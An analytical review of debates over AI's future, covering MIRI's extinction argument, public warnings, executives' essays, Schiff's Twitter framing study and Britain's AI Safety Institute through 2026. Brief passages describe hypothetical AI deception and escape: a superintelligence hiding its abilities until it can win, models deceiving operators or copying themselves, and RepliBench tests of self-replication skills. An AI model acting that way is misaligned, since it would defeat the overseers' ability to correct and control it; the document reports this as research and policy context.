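The charge of determinism is weakest against DAIR. Gebru objects to the belief that AI is "both inevitable and beyond our control", and the MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, describes DAIR as rooted in the belief that AI is not inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that DAIR rejects determinism, but still count it as determinist because it expects AI to deepen inequality if nobody resists. By that standard, almost any campaign against a social trend would be determinist.

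MIRI rejects oversight by the United States and a few allies as insufficient, and Andreessen wants to discard the precautionary principle. Someone persuaded by either would have little patience with a compromise on safety policy.

One text per camp is also a small sample. MIRI is near the pessimistic end of its camp. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who once suggested a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years and on another occasion suggested more than 50 percent. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90 percent. Someone who believes the lowest figure may prefer compulsory testing to a worldwide ban.

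Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same determinism in policy, for example in the fixed risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. They admit that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They recommend instead recording the harm AI systems actually do, trying out rules on a small scale and revising them. One objection is that nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. They reply that American nuclear regulators have updated their rules after accidents while also modelling rare disasters in advance, but leave open whether the comparison holds for AI, where the first catastrophe might cause extinction.

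### Three public warnings

MIRI wrote for readers willing to follow a long argument. Three shorter texts reached a much wider public.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) quotes the letter's warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

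Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI calls the three most cited living scientists in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

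In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement.

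The executives' absence from the 2025 statement is probably better evidence of their priorities than their signatures on the 2023 sentence. The 2023 sentence named no remedy, so an executive could sign it and carry on building more powerful models. A prohibition would have ruled out what OpenAI, for one, had publicly set out to build. The demand for public consent is also new, and it does not fit well with Oldenburg and Papyshev's description of believers in existential risk as favouring government by experts over democratic debate.

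A list of signatures shows that informed people are worried, but not whether their reasons are good. Bareis and colleagues looked for reasons in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold claims with little support. In some papers, the danger depended on AI becoming conscious, and few considered the infrastructure or companies that any such system would need. These criticisms of the papers are fair, but they matter less for MIRI's argument, which does not require a machine to have humanlike feelings or desires. The researchers also left out blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate the debate.

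### Altman and Amodei on abundance

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed the extinction statement. In the autumn of 2024 each published an essay about how much good AI could do.

In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman predicts widely shared prosperity and thinks superintelligence may be a few thousand days away. VentureBeat quotes his examples of what would follow, including "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics". Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about ten times as long and more cautious in tone. His best-known prediction, reproduced in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is a "compressed 21st century", in which AI helps biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He also expects AI to cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan.

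Barkett compares the two essays closely and finds four rhetorical operations in both:

- In self-exemption, the author disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei dislikes leaders who talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to foresee the permanent victory of liberal democracy.
- In teleological naturalisation, the author presents AI as the next stage of history rather than as the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. After the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, Altman sees a path "paved with compute, energy, and human will".
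- In qualified acknowledgement, the author admits a risk and quickly plays it down. On the loss of jobs, Altman writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- In implicit indispensability, the author describes a future that people could hardly reach without his company, while barely mentioning it. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and ends with the hope that "we" can play "some small role in making it real".

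Barkett's evidence for the first operation in Altman's essay is weak. Barkett cites Altman's remark that AI will "not be an entirely positive story", but Altman is admitting risk there, so the remark belongs under qualified acknowledgement. Barkett is also rather hard on Amodei, who lists five things that could slow progress even with very capable AI, including a lack of data and the time experiments take. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes Amodei's optimism look calculated. That may be true, but the list also gives critics something to check, unlike Altman's sequence of ages.

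### A shared position or a sales pitch

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and they differ in culture and attitude to risk, so each has a reason to sound unlike the other. Barkett suggests that their leaders may nevertheless argue in the same way because of the position the two companies share. Both are developing a technology that could change society, with a great deal of money at stake, critics watching and few established rules. Presenting AI as inevitable and beneficial helps to justify leaving its development to them. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance, and that no other company is in a similar enough position to serve as a comparison.

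Andreessen's manifesto suggests that the style extends beyond the heads of frontier AI companies. He does not run one, yet a year earlier he had denied being a utopian, placed AI in a long history of progress and dismissed the fear of unemployment. He wrote that "we are literally making sand think", while Altman marvels that humanity has learned to "melt sand" and turn it into computer chips. Both may be using the common language of Silicon Valley. Comparing what executives write before and after they leave an AI company would be a better test of whether their position affects what they write.

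Investors and regulators may also be the intended audience. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reads Altman's essay partly as a message about his business and its investors. Altman argues that the world needs to make computing power cheap and plentiful, which is also an argument for financing companies like his. Nine days after he published the essay, OpenAI announced it had raised $6.6 billion. The timing fits this reading but does not prove it, because talks with investors had begun before the essay appeared.

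Amodei explained that he had mostly written about risks because companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists". His explanation could be sincere, or it could be a more sophisticated way of winning trust than praising AI.

Barkett responds to the commercial reading by arguing that the essays also help create a new kind of authority, that of the executive as steward of humanity's future. Governments might need only disclosure rules if the essays are merely publicity, but if they give companies a claim to decide how society develops AI, Barkett would want public forums where the companies have to appear as businesses, with interests that others can challenge. However, executives have this authority only if people grant it, and Barkett's study doesn't show whether they do because it examined the essays and not their readers.

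### Do optimists and doomsayers share a creed?

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres instead attribute the resemblance between optimists and doomsayers to shared beliefs. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) connects both groups to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. Bareis and colleagues list them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to improve the human body and mind through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

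Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited the ambition to perfect humanity from twentieth-century eugenics. The movements, they say, share a hope that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any mental work a person can, will lead to a near-perfect future, perhaps spread across space. In their view, doomsayers and utopians want much the same future and both assume that somebody should build such a system. They disagree about how to build it, and doomsayers fear that badly built AI will ruin the chance of that future. Gebru and Torres conclude that, for safety, engineers should build systems for defined tasks, because they cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

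Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already replied to earlier versions of the argument in a 2023 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank. They objected that it resembles a conspiracy theory and lumps together philosophies that contradict one another. As transhumanists they have a stake in the dispute, but the manifestos partly support their objections. Andreessen does hope that humanity will settle other planets, and he lists the futurist Ray Kurzweil among his "patron saints". But MIRI's argument for a ban rests only on the premise that people want to stay alive, and MIRI would accept a delay of several generations.

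Treating the camps as a single group can also lead to mistakes. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policy, although Andreessen attacks that agenda by name. The bundle also does not explain why Bannon and Prince Harry signed the 2025 statement. Gebru and Torres may be right about where some founders of AI companies got their ambitions, but the origin of a fear does not determine whether it is justified.

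### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject predictions of both catastrophe and utopia. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow process in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. A model may pass a medical exam long before hospitals have tried it on patients, settled who is liable for its errors and retrained their staff.

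Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a helpful concept. They are more concerned with power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that people can use audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep a very capable system from gaining it. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Events can refute these predictions, unlike most of the claims in Andreessen's manifesto.

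Narayanan and Kapoor's first priority for safety policy is resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage from AI and recover from it, whatever form the damage takes. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would put much of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. They also favour incident reporting and whistle-blower protection. They warn against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a fault or break-in at one of them could then affect everybody.

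Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, similarly rejects the choice between utopia and dystopia, and wants people to discuss AI as a tool that humans direct and societies govern. He bases this partly on the claim that all existing systems, including large language models, are narrow systems for specific tasks. That claim is hard to maintain when the same model can write software, translate a contract and answer a medical question. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on it, because they focus mainly on how people put capable models to use.

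Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI about how much protection slow adoption offers. Cautious hospitals can delay a cure, but a system able to break into computers could do harm without any hospital adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to have capable AI too, and to learn from smaller failures. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to hide its abilities until it can win, which would leave defenders no smaller failures to learn from.

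The two might also clash over MIRI's proposed "off switch." MIRI hopes to win over people who do not expect extinction with an argument from resilience, that governments could use the switch in lesser emergencies, such as when bots spread false information during an epidemic. But the switch would require governments to track advanced hardware and confine frontier development to a limited number of monitored sites, the kind of concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

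## Who raises which problems: consultation responses, interviews and counts of attention

A strategy or manifesto has few authors, and their views may not be widely shared. To learn which groups worry about which dangers, researchers have also analysed hundreds of replies to a public consultation, interviewed people in several professions, and searched millions of short messages for keywords. Two of the largest studies use material from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are better evidence about the economic vision and the present-harms critique than about fear of extinction.

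### Replies to a draft law

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021 and invited comments. It received 304, far more than other technology bills had attracted, according to the news site Tech Monitor. Onur Bakiner, a political scientist, analysed 302 responses in *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law* (2023). He compared how different groups presented their concerns and what picture of AI lay behind them. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise his findings, the disagreements were about three things:

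- what AI fundamentally is, and how it relates to society, politics and law
- how far law can or should steer technology
- how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical debates

How a law defines AI determines whom it covers. In *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making* (2024), Lavorgna quotes a Commission definition from 2020, "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". That definition could include the formula a bank has used for decades to score loan applicants. A software company can object that such a formula is ordinary statistics and needs no special law, and a consumer group can reply that a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whatever the technique.

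The draft also gave people reason to argue about how far lawmakers should enter technical debates, because it required training data for high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors. A lawyer may see this as an ordinary duty of care, while an engineer may doubt that any large dataset could meet the requirement.

Bakiner found that the groups framed their concerns in distinct and often conflicting ways. Respondents also disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should inform regulation and what form legal oversight should take. So Europeans did not already share a single vision that the draft could put into law. Some of the disagreement continued after the Act was adopted. In May 2025, Malta's data protection authority announced a Commission report on the replies to 88 further questions about the Act's definition of AI and its list of banned practices, both of which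 had begun to apply three months earlier (IDPC, 2025).

Lavorgna studied lawmakers' ideas about AI in crime and security, building on criminologists' argument that common accounts of AI idealise its abilities and obscure its harms. A legislator who assumes that face recognition works will mainly worry about who may use it, while one who doubts this will also ask what happens to people it wrongly identifies.

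A consultation response is evidence of what an organisation wants a regulator to hear. A company that dislikes the cost of a rule will usually write about innovation rather than its profits. Respondents also comment on the draft they are given, and one about matters such as recruitment software and medical devices gave them little reason to mention extinction. To show that the responses changed the law, a researcher would have to find something in the final Act that was missing from the draft and that only one group had asked for.

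### Forty interviews in three countries

An interviewer can ask about things that people leave out of a formal submission. Vanessa Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng interviewed 40 people for a 2025 article that is also a chapter of *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026). The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes each and covered how interviewees understood AI, how their organisations used and talked about it, and what they expected of the future. The researchers then noted who was promoting each vision, what kind of AI it involved, and for whom it was desirable.

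Eighteen of the interviewees were in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. Sixteen were academics, nine worked in industry, eight in non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and seven in the media. Richter and her colleagues describe the sample as including people in government, but their breakdown by profession has no government category, so most of what they report about governments' wishes probably comes from people outside government. They interviewed no journalists or NGO staff in China. Few Chinese NGOs work on AI, and the journalists they approached declined because speaking to foreign researchers is sensitive for them.

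Richter and her colleagues do not date the interviews, but one remark suggests they took place in 2023. A Chinese interviewee complained that the country's technology sector chases trends set by the government or investors, and gave as examples the metaverse "last year" and large language models "this year".

They identify three dominant visions in each country:

| | Vision | Who holds or promotes it |
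|---|---|---|
| Germany | A race for sovereignty, which Germany can stay in through well-regulated innovation | Government, industry associations, NGOs |
| Germany | AI as a tool under human control | Academics, later also NGOs and industry |
| Germany | Cooperation across sectors and borders for the sake of innovation | Industry, allied advocacy groups, unions |
| United States | A race for global dominance | Government, and industry through lobbying |
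| United States | AI as the key technology of the future, with Silicon Valley companies at the centre of regulation | Large technology companies |
| United States | AI as a tool | Academics, NGOs, journalists, researchers in industry |
| China | AI as a trustworthy solution to inequality, crime and an ageing population | Many kinds of interviewee |
| China | A "stumbling AI superpower" | Interviewees both proud and worried |
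| China | A technology culture that wants quick returns and does long-term harm | Many interviewees, as a complaint |

The main conclusion is that no country holds a single vision of AI. This qualifies Katzenbach's earlier work with Bareis, which described one national story in each country's official strategies. A strategy contains what a government could agree on and publish, and people outside the ministry may want something different. In Germany, for example, some groups see European regulation as a competitive advantage, while industry complains that the rules are too general.

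The study was likely to find several visions because it deliberately recruited people from different sectors and looked for differences between them. It can't show how many Germans or Americans hold each one. The complaint about quick returns is hard to see as a vision of the future, but it shows that people in the field criticise the direction of AI even in China, where the central government sets it. One of these critics said that state support favours large companies over the small teams that produce breakthroughs.

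People in all three countries described a race and feared being left behind, and they seem to have measured their own country against what the others did best. Americans worried about China, while Chinese interviewees worried about their dependence on imported chips and wondered why nobody in China had matched ChatGPT. Some Chinese interviewees also idealised European regulation and called the EU's data protection law a "perfect protocol".

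None of the nine is the existential-risk vision. Those who describe AI as a tool want less talk of both utopia and doom. One German interviewee traced such talk to films such as *Terminator*. An American put it more bluntly: "that's like saying a hammer will do X. A hammer does nothing". Someone who thinks this way will look for dangers in particular applications and ask which person is responsible. The analogy is weaker for systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, and many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement would probably reject it.

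The interviews are most useful where they show how what people say in public differs from what they say in private. Staff at American technology companies said that they used "AI" in public because it sold well, but talked among themselves about specific models and functions. Interviewees also said that companies' ethics departments had limited power. One American said that officials so often describe AI in economic terms because they do not follow the language of technology but are used to hearing from economists.

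### How to count a frame

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested on a much larger scale whether American politicians respond to what the public says about AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) draws on 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mention artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Only 291 of the 612 members who used Twitter in that period wrote about AI.

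Schiff sorted these texts by three frames, using lists of keywords. The innovation list includes "growth", "startup" and "productivity". The ethics list includes "privacy", "bias" and "accountability", and the competition list includes "China", "arms race" and "national security". A text counts towards a frame if it contains at least one word from that frame's list, so it can count towards several. Schiff kept a word only if at least three quarters of its uses in a random sample had the intended meaning.

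He also checked the results by hand on 1,000 messages from the public and 1,000 from Congress. The lists worked well on the whole, but they did worst on ethics in the public's messages, where they missed 30 percent of the relevant ones.

Existential risk has no word list of its own. Words beginning with "safe" count as ethics, as do "humanity" and "threat", so messages about self-driving cars, biased recruitment software and human extinction could all count toward the same total. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame, which includes existential risk, became more prominent in the 2020s.

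In Congress, the ethics frame grew from almost no messages about AI to about half in three years, overtaking innovation, while the competition frame grew from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, ethics rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, and innovation stayed between 20 and 30 percent. More than 90 percent of the newspaper articles used the innovation frame, but that figure means little because a long article on any topic will often contain "change" or "growth".

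### Did the public lead Congress?

Schiff first compared weekly message counts. The table shows how many more messages members of Congress sent in a week when the public's messages on the same theme rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a number typically varies. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

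| Theme | Congress's weekly baseline | Additional messages | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's messages went with an increase of only 2.4 percent in the public's. But the comparison is within a single week, so it can't show who spoke first. When Schiff used the public's messages from one, two or three weeks earlier instead, the link weakened and was no longer significant.

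His second method, vector autoregression, deals with the order of events more directly. It predicts each group's attention from the recent past of all three groups at once. For Congress the equation is roughly

$$C_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(b_k C_{t-k} + p_k P_{t-k} + n_k N_{t-k}\right) + e_t$$

where *C*, *P* and *N* are the changes in the number of messages from Congress, messages from the public and newspaper articles, *t* is the week, and *e* is whatever the equation fails to predict. If the *p* terms improve the prediction, the public's earlier messages contain information about Congress's later ones that Congress's own past and the newspaper do not.

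The public's earlier attention to AI accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, and the newspaper's earlier attention accounted for 4 to 5 percent. Congress's earlier attention had no such effect on the public's. The same pattern appeared for attention to innovation, but not to ethics or competition. Schiff concludes that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but plays no special role in drawing their attention to its social and ethical implications.

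### What coming first can establish

The public's messages could predict those of Congress without influencing them, because both respond to the same events. If a company unveils a striking product on a Friday, enthusiasts will write about it that evening, while a member of Congress may wait for staff to draft something the following week. The public would then appear to lead even if no politician had read their messages. Schiff's models do not include elections or major events of this kind, and he warns that his methods offer only limited evidence of cause.

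He argues that outside events are less likely to explain a link that runs so strongly in one direction. This helps his case only a little, because the public sent about 31,000 messages a week and Congress about seven, so Congress could hardly have moved the public's total even if people were paying attention. A better test would find something that raised public attention in some districts but not others, such as a local factory's announcement that it would replace workers with AI, and compare what the districts' representatives did next.

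The finding about ethics is also less certain than it sounds. The data are too sparse to show a real difference between the estimated increases for innovation (20 percent) and ethics (13 percent). Members of Congress sent only about two messages a week about ethics, and Schiff's keywords missed many of the public's messages on the subject. He says the public could have some influence on this topic.

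People who use the hashtag #AI are more likely than Americans in general to be young, well educated, urban and male, and many probably work with the technology or sell it. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by an algorithm may complain about the benefits office and never use the hashtag.

Still, ethics went from almost nothing to half of Congress's messages about AI while the public's interest barely moved, so something else must have driven most of the rise. Journalists may have contributed, since the *New York Times*'s link to Congress's messages about ethics was about as large as the public's, with a p-value of 0.079. Academics and civil-rights organisations may have too, but Schiff did not count their messages separately. Their influence would fit the interviews, in which American NGOs and academics often argued for clearer accountability. Schiff's results concern what politicians talk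 about on Twitter, which does not commit anyone to a budget or a legal duty.

### What companies tell their investors

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a more recent count, covers companies instead of politicians or journalists. It found that the share of annual reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent (643 of 1,561) in 2025. The increase appears to be continuing in incomplete data for 2026.

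A total like this combines very different worries, such as a bank's fear that its lending software is biased and its fear that a rival will adopt AI first. Companies also have legal reasons to list anything that could later hurt investors, and their lawyers can copy a paragraph from a competitor's report. So the rise shows that companies now routinely warn investors about AI, but it is weak evidence that they have done anything to make AI safer.

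The share first rose sharply in 2023, from 4.8 to 9.8 percent, in reports that companies drafted in the months after ChatGPT's release. Most of these reports covered financial years that had ended in 2022, when few companies could have had much experience with the chatbot. The companies were therefore probably responding to the sudden attention to AI, or to what they expected AI to do next, rather than to harm it had already caused them.

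## Britain and the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the British government planned to leave AI to its existing regulators. That November it hosted an international summit on AI systems that might escape human control. Its focus shifted to growth and national security in early 2025, and returned to human control of AI in the autumn of 2026. Britain is a useful case for process tracing because ministers published their reasons at the time and the change in 2023 happened under a single prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

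### From white paper to safety institute

The government set out its original plan in a white paper, which announces policy before any legislation. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025) describes the plan as an attempt to balance flexibility for innovators against AI's risks without a general AI law. Existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and a way to contest decisions, in their own sectors. The financial regulator would deal with a bank's lending model, for example, and the medicines regulator with software that reads X-rays. This works for a product with one use, but a frontier model that can draft a loan agreement or a computer virus doesn't fall within any one sector, and no regulator had the job of testing one before release.

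The plan fitted the economic-revolution vision. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, British ministers had long wanted the country to be an "AI superpower" and liked to rank it third in the world. That rank depended heavily on Google DeepMind, a London-based company with an American owner. Without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 percent. In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, partly to give the country "sovereign capabilities" in large language models.

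The taskforce's purpose changed within months. In late May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. The three executives signed the extinction statement the following week, and in early June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned against a race to "God-like AI", became chair of the taskforce. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November, the AI Safety Institute.

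*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes Britain's shift to a perceived crisis after the release of the new models and to a frame that presented them as a threat to humanity. Without that frame, the sense of crisis might have led to different policies. Cheung's earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), mentions other troubles that came with ChatGPT and its competitors, including students who cheated, a German publisher that planned to replace editors, and Hollywood writers who went on strike. A government that saw these as the emergency could have turned to schools, employment law and copyright. Extinction would affect everyone and would probably result from the work of a few companies, so a government worried about it had reason to create an agency that could test their models and to hold a meeting of governments.

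The taskforce's history supports Cheung's account, because the government had promised the money before the warnings of extinction peaked. The purpose of the money changed afterwards.

The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Soviet satellite had alarmed Americans in 1957 because a rival had got ahead of them, whereas Donelan was worried about a technology that had surprised its own makers. The institute's mission was to minimise such surprises, and its early tests would probably cover four subjects:

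- help for criminals and hostile states, for example with cyberattacks, disinformation and biological or chemical weapons
- harm to society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological effects
- weaknesses in the safeguards and security of AI systems
- loss of control, for example if a model deceives its operators, copies itself or adapts to their attempts to intervene

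The institute's mandate, budget and testing programme now covered loss of control, but they created no legal duty. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and had no authority over releases. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. The government also expected it to make Britain a global hub for safety research and to encourage AI adoption, so the economic vision remained.

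### Who was left out

Cheung explains how the government's concerns changed, while Inga Ulnicane, a researcher on the politics of technology, focuses more on what the new approach left out. Her paper *Governance fix?* (2024) compares the British summit with early work on generative AI by the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly wealthy countries. She finds that a few developed countries dominated, treated AI mainly as a set of risks to manage, and gave the public little role. She calls this a "governance fix", in which experts quickly supply rules for a technology without public debate about its purpose.

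Her criticism applies to both sides of the argument over diversion. In a summary of the article, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, she writes that policymakers framed the debate largely as a choice between existential and immediate risks. This framing left little room to ask whether people wanted generative AI, or which social problems it should help solve.

The point about rich countries fits the G7 better than Bletchley Park, whose participants included China, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The point about the public is stronger. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained to Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. The government had promised safety "for the public interest", and Cheung observes that this phrase can justify many things as long as nobody defines the public. Parliament later had trouble reaching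 the experts too. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting, and was then given a date when MPs were away.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues object that officials described humanity at a crossroads but produced only voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes. This may have been the most that a large group of governments could agree on in a few months, but relying on goodwill soon caused problems. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 Britain's institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at the summit to allow it. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the MPs who had investigated called on the next government to name the developers responsible.

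A House of Lords committee thought policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The peers wanted more effort to exploit AI's opportunities and more attention to near-term security and social risks, a position that combines the economic vision with part of the present-harms critique. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

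### Four summits

Bletchley Park was the start of a series, and each later host chose a new name and a different emphasis.

| | Name | Main texts | Topics that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration, from 28 countries and the EU | Misuse of frontier models, loss of control, possible catastrophe |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; safety commitments from 16 companies | Safety, now alongside innovation and inclusion |
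| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without Britain or the United States | Access, jobs, energy use, market concentration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi declaration | Skills, access to computing power, science, growth; safety and trust as one theme of seven |

Loss of control was one of the reasons for holding the first summit, but by the fourth it was a small part of the programme. Growth and other subjects took its place. The Paris statement dealt with work, the environment and the power of large companies, which brought it closer to the present-harms critique than anything Britain had put at the centre of Bletchley Park. After the Delhi summit, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee of MPs that the summit's main question had been how to treat adoption and innovation "in sync" with trust,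 security and safety, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

These changes are better evidence of the hosts' priorities than of Britain's. President Macron wanted investment in French AI, and India wanted wider access to the technology for poorer countries. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

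The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to a regular scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the writing group. The report has continued even as the summits' topics have changed. More than 100 experts now contribute to it, and ministers have kept citing it even when they mainly wanted to talk about growth.

### From safety to security

The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government began drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports indicating that the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal obligations and make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers.

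In January 2025 the government instead published a plan for growth through AI. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent the latest edition of Bengio's report to the chair of a parliamentary committee, with a letter in which he promised that AI would help to deliver "a decade of national renewal" (Kyle, 2025). In February, days after the Paris summit, Kyle changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute.

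In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described what the institute had always done, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. That account is only partly right, because the institute's founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of its early tests. Kyle said other programmes in his department dealt with those problems. He also gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

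Kyle gave priority to harms caused by criminals or enemies over those that an ordinary employer or benefits office might cause with a biased system. He was not choosing future dangers over present ones, since two of the crimes he mentioned, fraud and child sexual abuse, already happen.

Loss of control does not fit that division well, since it could happen without anyone intending it, but Kyle kept it among the risks. Citing Bengio's report, he wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

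Spending does not suggest a retreat either. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £200 million from the last Spending Review and another £500 million in the latest Budget. The new money is for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the totals do not show how much goes towards preventing loss of control.

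Judging by its published research, the institute seems to have expanded its work on loss of control after "safety" was removed from its name. Two months after the renaming, it released RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission, such as obtaining money and computing power. It also began to fund outside research on keeping AI under human control. Its mandate no longer included bias, but it continued some work on society, including a study of how chatbots change political opinions, which had nearly 77,000 participants.

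### Growth first, then human control

For more than a year after the renaming, ministers continued to talk about AI mainly in terms of growth. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the minister began the government's reply with prosperity and new "AI growth zones" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). A month later, in a Lords debate on superintelligence, the government's spokeswoman, Baroness Lloyd, opened with AI's "transformative potential" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In April 2026, when asked about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan replied that regulators should oversee nearly all AI systems where people use them, which was essentially the position of the 2023 white paper (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

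Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in July 2026. His most obvious AI problems were economic. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that some data centres faced a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. He also inherited an institute that companies trusted, the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But AI was evidently not among his first concerns. Khan (2026) writes in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham has said he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for it.

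Pressure for a law grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, and there were reports that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. At the Labour Party conference, Narayan nevertheless said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His explanation, reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), was that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there.

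Lawyers disagreed. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the training is not banned. A ban would do little about models that American and Chinese companies train abroad and people in Britain use.

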